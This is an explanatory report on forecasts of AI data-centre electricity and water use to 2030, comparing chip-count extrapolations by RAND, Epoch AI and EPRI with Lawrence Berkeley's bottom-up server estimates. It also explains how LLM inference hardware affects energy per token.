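# Energy and Water Forecasts for AI Data Centres to 2030, and How Far They Depend on Inference Hardware

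## Units, data-centre basics and how language models are served

A data centre is a building full of servers, the computers that store data and run programs for other computers, together with the equipment that powers and cools them. Forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) to account for most of the growth in data centres up to 2030. Their estimates usually start from a rack of servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, gives one of the highest estimates, that AI alone could require 327 gigawatts of power by 2030.

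The AI work that could move to different hardware is mainly inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, as opposed to training it. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, assume that training took about 35% of the power that AI servers drew in the United States in 2024, which leaves roughly 65% for inference. Other machines can also do inference, including desktop computers whose main processor and GPU share a single pool of memory. Some of them draw far less power than a data-centre server, but they are also slower, and a machine that draws a tenth of the power for ten times as long uses the same amount of energy.

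### Capacity and consumption

A data centre's capacity is the most power it is designed to draw at any moment, measured in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Its consumption is the electricity it actually uses over a year, measured here in terawatt-hours (TWh). *Artificial intelligence*, an overview by the International Energy Agency (IEA), gives a capacity of 10 to 25 MW for a traditional data centre and more than 100 MW for the biggest AI sites. A year has 8,760 hours, so a 1 GW site running at full capacity all year would use 8.76 TWh, and a 100 MW site would use 0.876 TWh. The IEA equates a 100 MW site with 100,000 households, which works out at 8,760 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per household a year if the site always runs at full capacity.

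Real sites draw less power on average than their full capacity. The load factor is the average power drawn divided by capacity, and at a load factor of 50% a 100 MW site uses 0.438 TWh a year. For 2025, Gartner (2026), a market research firm, gives 104 GW and 447 TWh for the world's data centres. Dividing 447 by 104 × 8.76 gives a load factor of 49%, close to the 50% used here, if the gigawatts are peak capacity, as Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) takes them to be. Growth may explain some of the gap between average power and capacity, since a building that opened in October adds its full capacity to a year-end count but only three months of consumption.

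Smith and colleagues also use about 50%, which they attribute to spare equipment and maintenance, though they warn that there is almost no good data on this. Their figure applies to the grid connection that a site requests. "Capacity" can also mean the computing load that the building can serve, which is smaller, and it is not always clear which one a forecast counts. Electricity use can also rise while capacity stays the same, as in one of their scenarios, where inference servers run at higher load and draw more power when idle. RAND's 327 GW would mean about 2,860 TWh a year at full load and about 1,430 TWh at half load.

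### From the chip to the grid connection

Forecasters who count chips begin with thermal design power (TDP), the maximum sustained power for which a manufacturer rates a chip. The chip usually draws less. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, cautions that actual draw varies with the workload, and Smith and colleagues put an idling AI server at 20% of its rated power, on the strength of measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory. (When they write of a server's "utilisation" they mean the share of its maximum computing that it does, so the word does not stand for load factor.)

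AI chips draw only part of a data centre's power, so forecasters estimate the total with an overhead multiplier, which is total facility power divided by the power of the AI chips alone. Epoch AI calculates one from the specifications of NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 GPUs. The servers draw 1.53 times as much power as their GPUs because they also contain main processors and internal links. Network switches and management machines multiply that by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and power conversion losses multiply it again by 1.4. The product is 2.44, which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5 when it estimates the power needs of all AI chips sold. By the same factors, the 100 MW site has about 71 MW for computing equipment, of which 63 MW goes to servers, including 41 MW for their GPUs.

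For the previous generation of NVIDIA servers, the H100, Epoch AI's *Estimation* uses factors of 1.82 for all the other computing equipment and 1.14 for the building in 2023. Multiplied together, they give 2.07, so the same 100 MW would feed 48 MW of GPUs. The entire difference from the earlier result comes from the building factor, known as power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total facility energy divided by the energy of the computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour of computing needs another 0.2 kilowatt-hours for cooling, fans, pumps and losses, as Koomey explains in *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*. The earlier factor of 1.4 is a peak PUE, measured when the site runs at maximum. Averages over a year are lower, and Smith and colleagues estimate 1.145 for American AI facilities in 2024. Peak PUE applies to power, in gigawatts,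 and average PUE to energy used over time, in terawatt-hours. Applying 1.4 to a year's computing energy at such facilities would overstate the total by more than a fifth.

If new hardware cuts chip power by one watt, power drawn at the grid connection falls by 2.44 watts only if all other power use falls in proportion. The power used by main processors and network switches may not.

### Water

Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres that a data centre uses on site per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. This is direct water, and most of it evaporates in cooling towers. Indirect water is what power stations use to generate the site's electricity. Jiang, Basu Roy and colleagues (2025), in *ThirstyFLOPS*, combine the two:

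water = E × (WUE + PUE × EWF)

E is the energy used by the computing equipment, and EWF, the energy water factor, is the litres of water consumed per kilowatt-hour generated. PUE multiplies only the second term because the power station has to supply the whole building, including cooling. At half load and a PUE of 1.14, the 100 MW site takes 438 million kWh a year from the grid, of which 384 million reach the computing equipment. Real values of WUE and EWF vary a great deal, but if both were one litre per kilowatt-hour, direct water use would be 384 million litres a year and indirect use 438 million.

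Jiang and colleagues find that indirect water use can be comparable to direct use. According to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it can exceed direct use, particularly where steam-driven power stations supply the grid. Wind and solar panels need almost no water to run, but Jiang and colleagues list nuclear and hydroelectric power, which are also low-carbon, among the sources with higher water factors than coal or gas. They count separately the water used to make the chips.

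Water withdrawal is all the water taken from a source, while water consumption is the part that is not returned, mostly because it evaporates. Koomey points out that companies report WUE on either basis, and that almost none of them separate drinking water from reclaimed wastewater, so two published values may not be comparable. Both terms of the formula are proportional to E, so hardware that did the same work on half the energy would halve both direct and indirect water use, provided that the site, cooling and power supply stayed the same.

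### One request, from prompt to answer

A large language model consists mainly of its weights, a long list of numbers set during training. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has about 8 billion weights, which fill 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory at two bytes each. Willison's *NVIDIA DGX Spark + Apple Mac Studio = 4x Faster LLM Inference* describes a demonstration in which EXO Labs ran this model with a prompt of 8,192 tokens.

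The first stage is prefill, in which the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It uses each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. Prefill takes roughly two operations per weight per token, or about 130 trillion operations for this prompt. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine that performs 100 trillion operations a second, would need at least 1.3 seconds, and Apple's M3 Ultra, which performs 26 trillion, would need at least 5.

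During prefill, every layer of the model also computes two sets of numbers for each token, its keys and values, which the model will need again for every later token. The chip stores them in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. *Profiling Large Language Model Inference on Apple Silicon* (Benazir and Lin, 2025) gives the model's layout as 32 layers, with eight sets of keys and values per layer and 128 numbers in each key and each value. At two bytes per number, the cache takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 131 kilobytes, per token and 1.07 GB for the whole prompt.

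Decode then produces the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chip must read all the weights and the entire cache, about 17 GB, but it does very little arithmetic on each byte. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read its memory, therefore limits decode speed. The DGX Spark can read 273 GB a second, which limits it to about 16 tokens a second on this request. The M3 Ultra, at 819 GB a second, could reach about 48.

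Engineers summarise this with the roofline model, which *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to both stages:

attainable speed = min(peak compute, bandwidth × intensity)

Intensity is the number of operations per byte read. Decode for a single user has an intensity of about 1 (two operations on each two-byte weight). The M3 Ultra would need an intensity of about 32 to keep its arithmetic units busy, and the DGX Spark about 370. EXO Labs used this difference by running prefill on the Spark, sending the cache to the M3 Ultra over a network cable, and running decode there, for a 2.8-fold gain in performance. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, note that data centres also often run prefill and decode on different servers, and that nobody had yet designed a GPU solely for language-model inference.

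Data centres reduce the memory traffic per token during decode by batching requests. A chip that handles 16 users' requests together reads the weights once per step and produces 16 tokens from that reading. It must still read a separate cache for each request. With 16 requests like the one above, a step reads 16 GB of weights and 17 GB of caches, or about 2.1 GB per token, compared with 17 GB for a single user. Memory traffic per token therefore falls only about eightfold. Larger batches reduce it further, but never below the 1.07 GB of each request's own cache.

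*SPAD* (2025) models decode as becoming more compute-bound at large batch sizes, but according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, the part of decode that reads the key-value caches stays memory-bound at any batch size. Larger batches also need more memory, as *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) stresses. Some models reduce this need by sharing keys and values within a layer. Llama 3.1 8B does this, and its cache would otherwise be four times as large.

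Batch size depends on traffic as well as on the chip. A busy public service can fill a batch within moments, while a desktop computer typically handles one request at a time. The result of an energy comparison between the two can change greatly with the batch size the tester picked.

### Where the memory sits

A discrete GPU has its own memory, separate from that of the main processor (the CPU). AMD's MI300X, for example, has 192 GB of its own memory and a standard PCIe connection to the host computer, according to training slides from DiRAC, a British supercomputing facility. Data-centre GPUs mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies mounted right beside the processor. Phones, laptops and most unified-memory machines use low-power memory (LPDDR). Ma and Patterson give approximate bandwidths of 1,638 GB a second for a current HBM stack and 51 GB a second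 for a 16 GB LPDDR module.

In a unified-memory machine, the CPU and GPU directly share one physical pool of memory. Apple's M-series chips work this way, as do AMD's Strix Halo and NVIDIA's GB10, the chip inside the DGX Spark. All of these chips contain a GPU, so the relevant comparison is between unified-memory machines and those with a *discrete* GPU, which has its own memory.

Unified memory is also used in large, high-power chips. AMD's MI300A connects 24 CPU cores and 228 GPU compute units to 128 GB of shared HBM, and AMD (2025) rates it at 550 watts, or 760 with liquid cooling. The El Capitan supercomputer contains 44,544 of them. In *Dissecting CPU-GPU Unified Physical Memory on AMD MI300A APUs*, Wahlgren, Schieffer and colleagues (2025) adapted six scientific programs to the shared memory and cut their memory needs by up to 44%, because the programs no longer kept duplicate copies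 of data for the CPU and GPU. They contrast this hardware with NVIDIA's Unified Virtual Memory, which is software that makes two separate memories look like one by moving data between them, a process that often slows programs considerably.

NVIDIA's Grace superchips lie in between. NVIDIA describes Grace Hopper as having a CPU with up to 512 GB of LPDDR and a GPU with up to 96 GB of HBM, joined by a 900 GB-a-second link. The link is coherent, which means the hardware keeps data consistent between the two chips, so either can read the other's memory without first copying it. The CPU and GPU still have separate physical memories, unlike in the MI300A, and *Inter-APU Communication on AMD MI300A Systems via Infinity Fabric* (2025) draws the same contrast. The GB200 rack behind Epoch AI's multiplier also has Grace processors, so some of the "GPU racks" in the forecasts are already hybrids of this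 kind.

The last column below shows each machine's peak bandwidth divided by the 17 GB that one decode step reads in the Llama example. These figures are upper limits on speed for a single user, and real speeds are lower.

| Machine | CPU and GPU memory | Memory available to the GPU | Peak bandwidth (GB/s) | Ceiling (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA RTX A6000 | Separate | 48 GB | 768 | 45 |
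| NVIDIA DGX Spark | Shared | 128 GB LPDDR | 273 | 16 |
| Apple M3 Ultra (EXO Labs' machine) | Shared | 256 GB LPDDR | 819 | 48 |
| AMD MI300A | Shared | 128 GB HBM | 5,300 | 310 |
| NVIDIA Grace Hopper | Separate, coherent link | 96 GB HBM, plus the CPU's LPDDR | 3,000 (HBM) | 175 |

Sharing memory between the CPU and GPU explains little of the spread by itself. Once a model is loaded, the heavy traffic in decode is between the GPU and the memory that holds the weights. That traffic is 17 GB per step whether or not the CPU can also use the memory. A large shared pool helps most when a model would not otherwise fit. Benazir and Lin could run a heavily compressed model with 405 billion weights on a single Mac with 192 GB. A discrete GPU with 24 or 48 GB would have to fetch much of that model from the host's slower memory.

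Researchers compare the energy use of such machines by energy per token, the joules of electricity used for each token processed or produced. The figure is hard to interpret without its boundary, meaning which equipment the measurement covers. By Epoch AI's factors, one joule in the GPU corresponds to about 1.7 joules across all the computing equipment and 2.4 at the grid connection of a site at peak. A wall-socket reading for a desktop machine already includes its CPU, memory and power supply, so comparing it with a reading from a GPU's own power sensor unfairly favours the GPU. The energy ratio is the energy the new hardware needs for a piece of work divided by the energy the assumed hardware needs, both measured at the same boundary, so a ratio below 1 is a saving.

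## Gigawatt forecasts extrapolated from chip production

Companies that run AI servers rarely publish how much electricity those servers use. Google disclosed AI's share of its energy for 2019 to 2021 and has since stopped. Some forecasters therefore start from the supply of chips, which they can estimate from company accounts and analysts' reports. They multiply the number of chips of each type by that type's rated power (TDP), add up the results over the chips still in use, and apply an overhead multiplier for everything else in the building:

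capacity = overhead multiplier × sum of (chips in use × TDP)

*Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which Epoch AI wrote for the American electricity research institute EPRI, gives power figures for NVIDIA's H100 chip. The chip has a thermal design power (TDP) of 700 watts, but a server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, and a large cluster needs about 1,500 watts per chip. A million H100s therefore have a combined TDP of 0.7 GW but need about 1.5 GW of data-centre capacity. The Memphis site where the AI company xAI trained its Grok 3 model had 100,000 H100s and a peak capacity of about 150 MW, which is also about 1,500 watts per chip.

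To reach 2030, forecasters then extend the present total along a growth rate, which they take from chip production, computing power or company spending.

### Counting chips by revenue

Chip companies do not consistently publish how many AI chips they sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates sales for NVIDIA, the largest seller, by dividing revenue by price. NVIDIA reports its AI computing revenue every quarter. Epoch AI uses the company's remarks to investors to split this revenue between chip generations, then divides each part by an estimated average price, such as $33,000 to $42,000 for each GPU in a GB200 system. It estimates that NVIDIA had sold 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China by October 2025. NVIDIA's own figures are 4 million and 3 million, so the estimate is too high for Hopper and about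 15% too low for Blackwell, and the errors partly cancel when the chip counts are converted to gigawatts.

The evidence is thinner for Google and Amazon, which design their own chips. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, which holds these estimates, the upper bound of most 90% intervals is about twice the lower bound.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips alone accounted for 11.8 GW at the end of 2025, a figure Business Today (2026) took from Stanford University's annual AI Index. Epoch AI multiplies this by 2.5 to get about 30 GW for the data centres needed to run all the chips, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the more exact figure of 29.6 GW. Epoch AI extrapolated part of the last quarter's data from earlier sales. It also does not subtract retired chips, though leaving them in makes little difference while sales grow so fast.

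A larger problem is that the count includes delivered chips that do not yet have a building to run in. In a separate analysis of who owns AI computing, Epoch AI assumed that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. Chips equivalent to 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, but on that assumption only the equivalent of about 16 million were running.

### Counting chips by packaging

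De Vries-Gao (2025), in a commentary in *Joule*, reached a comparable figure from manufacturing. The leading AI chips all go through CoWoS, a packaging process in which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC mounts a processor and its high-bandwidth memory together on a silicon base. TSMC said that demand for CoWoS exceeded its supply in both 2023 and 2024, so packaging limited how many AI chips anyone could make. Analysts put TSMC's packaging capacity at 126,500 wafers (the silicon discs from which it cuts these bases) in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024, and estimated how many went to NVIDIA and AMD. De Vries-Gao used the size of each chip's base to calculate how many fit on a wafer.

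| Chip generation | Wafers, 2023–24 | Chips per wafer | Chips (millions) | TDP per chip | TDP per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Ampere | 27,642 | 28 | 0.77 | 400 W | 11 kW |
| NVIDIA Hopper | 142,701 | 29 | 4.14 | 700 W | 20 kW |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | 43,000 | 7 | 0.30 | 700–1,000 W | 5–7 kW |
| AMD MI200 | 10,442 | 16 | 0.17 | 500 W | 8 kW |
| AMD MI300 | 32,774 | 12 | 0.39 | 750 W | 9 kW |

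The NVIDIA and AMD chips have a combined TDP of 3.8 GW, but the two companies used only 57% of the packaging capacity. Most of the rest went to companies such as Broadcom, which makes Google's chips. De Vries-Gao had no power ratings for those chips and assumed the same power per wafer, which raises the total to 6.7 GW. Other server components add 79%, bringing it to 12.0 GW. At 65% of rated power and a PUE of 1.2, all these systems would draw 9.4 GW on average, or 82 TWh over a year. The NVIDIA and AMD systems alone would use 46 TWh.

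De Vries-Gao projected an average draw of up to 23 GW for the end of 2025, assuming that packaging would double again. Dividing by 0.65 converts this to about 35 GW of capacity, roughly a fifth more than the 29.6 GW Epoch AI counted.

TSMC's packaging capacity does seem to have doubled from 2024 to 2025. Estimates collected by Epoch AI put monthly capacity at about 14,500 wafers at the end of 2023, 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025 (taking the middle of each range). If capacity grew steadily within each year, TSMC could have packaged about 312,000 wafers in 2024 and 645,000 in 2025. The chips' total power need not have doubled, because NVIDIA was moving from Hopper to Blackwell. The Hopper chips from one wafer account for 20 kW, while the Blackwell chips account for at most 14 kW. The Blackwell figure assumes 14 chips per wafer, which is Morgan Stanley's estimate and twice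 de Vries-Gao's cautious one. That drop of about 30% in power per wafer could explain most of the gap between the two counts.

### How much depends on the multiplier

Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.5 describes GB200 NVL72 racks, but many of the chips in the count are in other machines. These chips include older H100s, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's processors.

With a multiplier of 2.0, the same 11.8 GW of chips would need 23.6 GW of data centres, 6 GW less. This multiplier is reasonable, since Epoch AI says in its own chip database that a data centre's total power is roughly twice that of its chips. The other published factors fall in between. Epoch AI's factor for H100 clusters, 2.07, gives 24.4 GW. EPRI's 1,500 watts per H100 and de Vries-Gao's allowances for servers and cooling both imply a factor of about 2.15, which gives 25 GW.

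For estimating capacity, a multiplier of 2.5 has the advantage over 2.07 that it allows for peak cooling, but evidence from real sites is mixed. The Memphis site supports a multiplier of 2.1. According to EPRI, OpenAI's planned site in Abilene, Texas, would have 1.2 GW for 400,000 Blackwell GPUs. That is 3,000 watts per GPU, three times the 1,000-watt rating EPRI gives for the B200, although the plan may include room for later expansion.

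With any of these multipliers, at least half of the counted capacity serves something other than the AI chips, so a forecast that assumed a different kind of machine would need a new multiplier as well as a new chip rating.

### RAND's 327 gigawatts

The best-known extrapolation is a January 2025 RAND study by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim. According to EPRI, they started from 10.7 GW of AI capacity at the beginning of 2025. They expected AI data centres to need another 10 GW that year, for a total that ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives as about 21 GW. They forecast 68 GW in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030. All the world's data centres had a total capacity of 88 GW in 2022, according to the RAND findings reprinted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*.

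Going from 68 to 327 GW in three years requires growth of about 69% a year. EPRI traces this rate to an earlier estimate by Sevilla and colleagues that production of AI chips could grow by 30% to 100% a year, with 70% as the middle case. They were estimating what factories could make, but actual sales also depend on demand. RAND presents 327 GW as what AI would need if exponential growth in chip supply continued.

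The forecast also depends on whether the 70% growth rate applies to total capacity or to the capacity added each year. EPRI applied it to the total capacity in use and got 140 GW for 2030, less than half of RAND's figure. RAND's figures are close to what results if the amount added each year grows by 70%, starting with 10 GW in 2025. The table compares the two calculations.

| End of year | Additions grow 70% a year (GW) | Total grows 70% a year (GW) | RAND's figure (GW) |
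|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 21 | 17 | 21 |
| 2026 | 38 | 29 | |
| 2027 | 67 | 49 | 68 |
| 2028 | 116 | 84 | |
| 2029 | 199 | 142 | |
| 2030 | 341 | 241 | 327 |

The first column rises faster because the capacity added in 2025 was about equal to the capacity already running, so the total doubles in the first year. The remaining difference comes from the dates. EPRI's 140 GW is reached after five years of growth, which is the end of 2029 if its baseline is for the start of 2025, whereas RAND's 327 GW fits the end of 2030. At 70% annual growth, one year changes the total by 100 GW or more.

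Growth in additions is the more natural of the two readings for a forecast about chip production, since each year's output adds to the stock. Under this reading, the total is extremely sensitive to the growth rate. From the same start, it would reach 138 GW at the end of 2030 if additions grew by 30% a year, and 641 GW if they doubled every year. Both rates are within the range that Sevilla and colleagues considered possible. Retirements matter much less. If every chip installed by the end of 2025 had gone out of service by 2030, RAND's total would fall by 21 GW, or about 6%.

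### Dividing computing growth by efficiency growth

RAND's extrapolation leaves little room for better hardware. If factories make 70% more chips each year and each chip draws the same power, capacity grows by 70% however much work the chips do. EPRI's main calculation starts from the work instead:

growth in power = growth in computing ÷ growth in computing per watt

The total computing speed of installed NVIDIA chips was growing 2.3-fold a year, and leading chips were becoming 1.4 times as efficient each year. Power would therefore grow about 1.64-fold a year, and at that rate 10 GW would become about 120 GW after five years.

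Estimates based on chip counts and electricity use give the 10 GW baseline some independent support. Epoch AI had estimated that the AI chips in use in mid-2024 were equivalent to about 4 million H100s, which would draw 6 GW at 1,500 watts each. On the recent trend, that would reach about 9 GW by 2025. AI servers used about 15% of the world's data-centre electricity in 2024, an average of 7 GW, which implies about 10 GW of capacity if they drew 70% of their rated power.

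EPRI assumed that half of the 10 GW was in the United States, and so projected American growth from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030. The United States used about 45% of the world's data-centre electricity, but it held 75% of the computing power in a dataset of large AI supercomputers. If 75% were the right share, the same world total of 100 GW would mean 75 GW in the United States.

The efficiency rate is just as uncertain, and it directly affects how far the forecasts depend on hardware. The 1.4-fold annual gain comes from nine widely used AI chips. A larger set of 47 GPUs improved by only 26% a year, and the step from the H100 to the B200 was equivalent to 27% a year. With 1.26 in place of 1.4, power grows 1.83-fold a year and the world total reaches about 200 GW, 80 GW more than with 1.4. The larger sample is statistically firmer, as EPRI notes, but it may be less representative of the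 chips AI companies buy.

They also estimated capacity from spending. The largest cloud companies were raising their spending on AI data centres by about 40% a year, and if that continued, new capacity would add up to about 100 GW worldwide by 2030. With the 5% growth that Bloomberg Intelligence forecast, the total would be 60 GW. Efficiency gains have almost no effect on this estimate. Chips were gaining about 40% a year in computing per watt and 30% in computing per dollar, so a dollar of spending bought about the same number of watts each year.

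The effect of a better chip on these forecasts depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. If AI companies want a given amount of computing, a chip that uses half the energy per computation halves the power capacity they need. If they have a given budget, and the better chip costs the same per watt, they buy twice the computing and need the same capacity as before. EPRI's report warns that a breakthrough in efficiency might speed up the growth of computing instead of slowing the growth of power, particularly if AI companies are limited by power.

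They used a similar division for the largest individual training runs, but also divided by the growth in run duration, because longer runs spread the same work over more time and lower the peak power. If computing grows fourfold a year, duration 1.26-fold and efficiency 1.4-fold, power grows about 2.3-fold. They expected duration to grow more slowly in future, so they projected faster growth in power, from 100–150 MW in 2025 to 4–16 GW in 2030. RAND's figure for 2030 is 8 GW. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading machine of June 2030 will need 9 GW and have 2 million chips. That is 4,500 watts per chip, three times EPRI's figure for an H100 in a cluster, so a forecast that multiplied future chip numbers by today's wattage would be far too low.

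EPRI did not model limits on power supply and does not regard the individual projections as robust evidence for the end of the decade. In its own summary, Epoch AI calls a world total above 100 GW "plausible". IFP, an American think tank, compared several methods and estimated that AI data centres could need more than 130 GW of *additional* power worldwide by 2030, though growth forecasts varied significantly with the method.

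### Testing the forecasts against the 2025 count

Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025 allows a first check. RAND's path had reached about 21 GW by then, and the count is 29.6 GW, or 23.6 GW with a multiplier of 2.0. If only four-fifths of the chips sold were already running, these become roughly 24 and 19 GW. RAND's forecast for the first year was therefore about right or somewhat low. EPRI's main growth rate would have taken 10 GW at the start of 2025 to only about 16 GW at the end, which is below every version of the count. (Its authors did say that their spending-based rate understated short-run growth, because a single year's investment could pay for as much capacity as already existed.)

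Chip sales have also kept pace with RAND's assumption. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Dividing that by an efficiency gain of 1.4 gives growth of nearly 80% a year in the electrical power of new chips, a little above the 70% behind RAND's figures. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total computing power of installed chips has grown faster still, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

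This only weakly supports the 327 GW figure, because exponential growth puts most of the construction in the final years. In the reconstruction above, AI companies add 10 GW in 2025 and 142 GW in 2030. The 2030 addition alone would exceed the 104 GW that Gartner gives for all the world's data centres in 2025. Shortages of memory and grid connections could push growth below the trend well before 2030, and the 2025 count could not show whether they will.

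The gigawatt figures also overstate the power in use. Epoch AI's total is based on TDP, so it is the power needed if every chip ran at full power at once. Business Today wrongly reported this 29.6 GW maximum as power that AI data centres "were using". At that power, they would have consumed 259 TWh in a year, whereas Joule Post's *How Much Energy Does an AI Data Center Use?* (2026) cites a Gartner estimate of 95 TWh for AI servers in 2025. Much of the difference arises because many of the chips arrived during the year, and some may come from cooling, but part of it arises because chips ran below their rated power. EPRI cites an average of about 70% of rated power for AI servers, close to de Vries-Gao's 65%.

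A chip count is most reliable as an upper limit, because data centres can't run more chips than factories have made. LEI (2025), an economics consultancy, added up American grid operators' forecasts of growth in data-centre demand, converted the gigawatts into chips, and compared the result with what the world's factories could produce. It concluded that chip supply could not meet the forecasts. Several utilities may each have been planning for the same data centre, and counting chips avoids this double counting.

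The growth rate affects a 2030 forecast more than the other choices do. The table extends Epoch AI's count by five years, to the end of 2030, using three of the growth rates in EPRI's study. These rates come from company spending (40%), computing divided by efficiency (64%) and chip production (70%), and the table applies each to total capacity.

| Growth per year | From 29.6 GW (multiplier 2.5) | From 23.6 GW (multiplier 2.0) |
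|---|---|---|
| 40% | 159 GW | 127 GW |
| 64% | 351 GW | 280 GW |
| 70% | 420 GW | 335 GW |

Replacing the GB200-based multiplier with 2.0 lowers each result by a fifth, while moving from the highest growth rate to the lowest cuts it by more than 60%. Applied to the newer count, even EPRI's 64% growth rate gives totals around RAND's 327 GW. The large gap between the two studies' published figures therefore comes more from their starting points, dates and arithmetic than from disagreement about how fast AI is growing.

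## Forecasts built from server stocks and workload models

RAND and Epoch AI started from the number of chips factories could make. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory instead estimate how many servers are in use in the United States and how much electricity each one draws over a year, which gives consumption directly. The IEA does much the same for the whole world. Consultancies and property firms also publish forecasts, mostly in gigawatts and from models they keep private.

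### From shipments to terawatt-hours

Shehabi, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, wrote the laboratory's main study at the request of Congress. They call the method "bottom-up":

consumption = PUE × sum of (servers in use × average power per server × 8,760 hours)

They do this calculation for each type of server and use a similar method for storage drives and network switches. They estimate the number of servers in use by adding up shipments over one server lifetime, which they put at 4.4 years until 2019 and 5.7 years by 2023. The shipment figures are proprietary data from the market research firms IDC and Omdia, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but can't verify the data behind it.

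Average power depends on how much of the time a server is working:

average power = working power × share of time working + idle power × share of time idle

A server with eight H100 GPUs and a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts averaged 74% of that power while working in tests. Shehabi and colleagues rounded this down to 70%, or 7.1 kilowatts, because commercial work is more varied, and put idle power at 20%, or 2 kilowatts. They assumed that training servers work 80% of the time and inference servers 40%, which gives average power of 6.1 kilowatts for training and 4.1 for inference. With a PUE of 1.145, a million of these inference servers would use about 41 TWh a year.

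The evidence behind these inputs is uneven. For PUE, the researchers ran more than a million simulations covering nine cooling systems and the weather at 965 stations, though they warn that real cooling systems rarely perform as designed. The 40% for inference came from conversations with industry experts, with almost no measurements to check it against. The 70% came entirely from training runs, but decode leaves much of a GPU's arithmetic hardware idle, so an inference server may well draw a different share of its rated power.

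The method gives 176 TWh for 2023, or 4.4% of American electricity use. Servers used nearly 100 TWh of this, with GPU servers using more than 40 TWh. Storage used 16 TWh, and cooling and other building equipment used about 30% of the total.

The same laboratory's 2016 study, which used this method, projected that electricity use would stay flat through 2020 if trends at the time continued. Actual use in 2018–2020 was above all its scenarios because none of them included the rise of AI. The study also made a smaller error in the other direction by assuming that the power of high-end servers would keep growing by 7% a year. At that rate they would have reached 20 kilowatts by 2020, about twice what the most powerful servers drew even in 2024.

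### The low and high cases for 2028

Shehabi and colleagues forecast that data centres in the United States will use 325 to 580 TWh of electricity in 2028. They got the low figure by setting every uncertain input to its lowest value, and the high figure by setting every one to its highest.

| Assumption for 2028 | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| GPU shipments | IDC's 2023 forecast | IDC's 2024 forecast |
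| AI servers in use | 8 million | 12 million |
| Working power, as a share of rated power | 60% | 80% |
| Time working, training servers | 75% | 85% |
| Time working, inference servers | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Average PUE of all data centres | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| Electricity used by servers | 240 TWh | 380 TWh |
| Total consumption | 325 TWh | 580 TWh |

The number of AI servers matters most, since the high case has 50% more of them. IDC raised its GPU forecast after AI activity increased in 2024, and the low case assumes that this increase does not last. The power servers draw while working matters second most. Raising it from 60% to 80% of rated power adds 22% to an inference server's average draw, while going from the lowest to the highest value for time spent working adds only 6%.

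That last range was far too narrow. The next edition cut the figure for inference to about half the lowest value previously considered.

### The 2026 edition

Smith and colleagues published this update in June 2026. Its estimate for 2024 is 192 TWh, at the low end of the earlier range, mainly because suppliers had shipped fewer GPUs than IDC first reported and the team revised its assumptions about inference servers. The new central estimate is 464 TWh for 2028, near the middle of the earlier range, and 649 TWh for 2030, or 11.8% of American electricity.

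Several experts told Smith and colleagues that inference servers are much less busy than the team had assumed, because companies install enough of them to meet peak demand. The team therefore assumes 20% utilisation in 2030, about the same as for ordinary company servers. At that level, the H100 server in the example would average 3.1 kilowatts instead of 4.1.

Idle time accounts for 1.6 of those 3.1 kilowatts. A new machine that used less energy per token but the same power when idle would therefore reduce only the other 1.5 kilowatts, which is less than half of the electricity this forecast assigns to inference servers.

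Smith and colleagues also changed one assumption at a time to see how much each one matters.

| Scenario | Change from the central estimate | US consumption in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | | 649 TWh |
| Consolidated Deployment | 15% fewer GPUs and custom AI chips | 578 TWh |
| High ASIC | 15% more custom AI chips | 664 TWh |
| Low Accelerator Lifetime | AI servers last 4 years instead of 5 | 590 TWh |
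| High Inference Energy | Inference utilisation and idle power both 30% instead of 20% | 782 TWh |
| All low values together | | 521 TWh |
| All high values together | | 843 TWh |

The largest single change comes from how operators run inference servers, which adds 133 TWh without adding servers as the load factor rises from 50% to 60%. Experts disagreed about idle power. Some thought it could reach half of rated power in practice because operators may keep servers in a more active state for faster responses, while a hardware architect at a large chip company confirmed the 20% figure.

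The shorter lifetime lowers consumption only because shipments stay fixed in the model, so fewer servers are in use at any time. If operators replaced the machines that failed early, the reduction would disappear.

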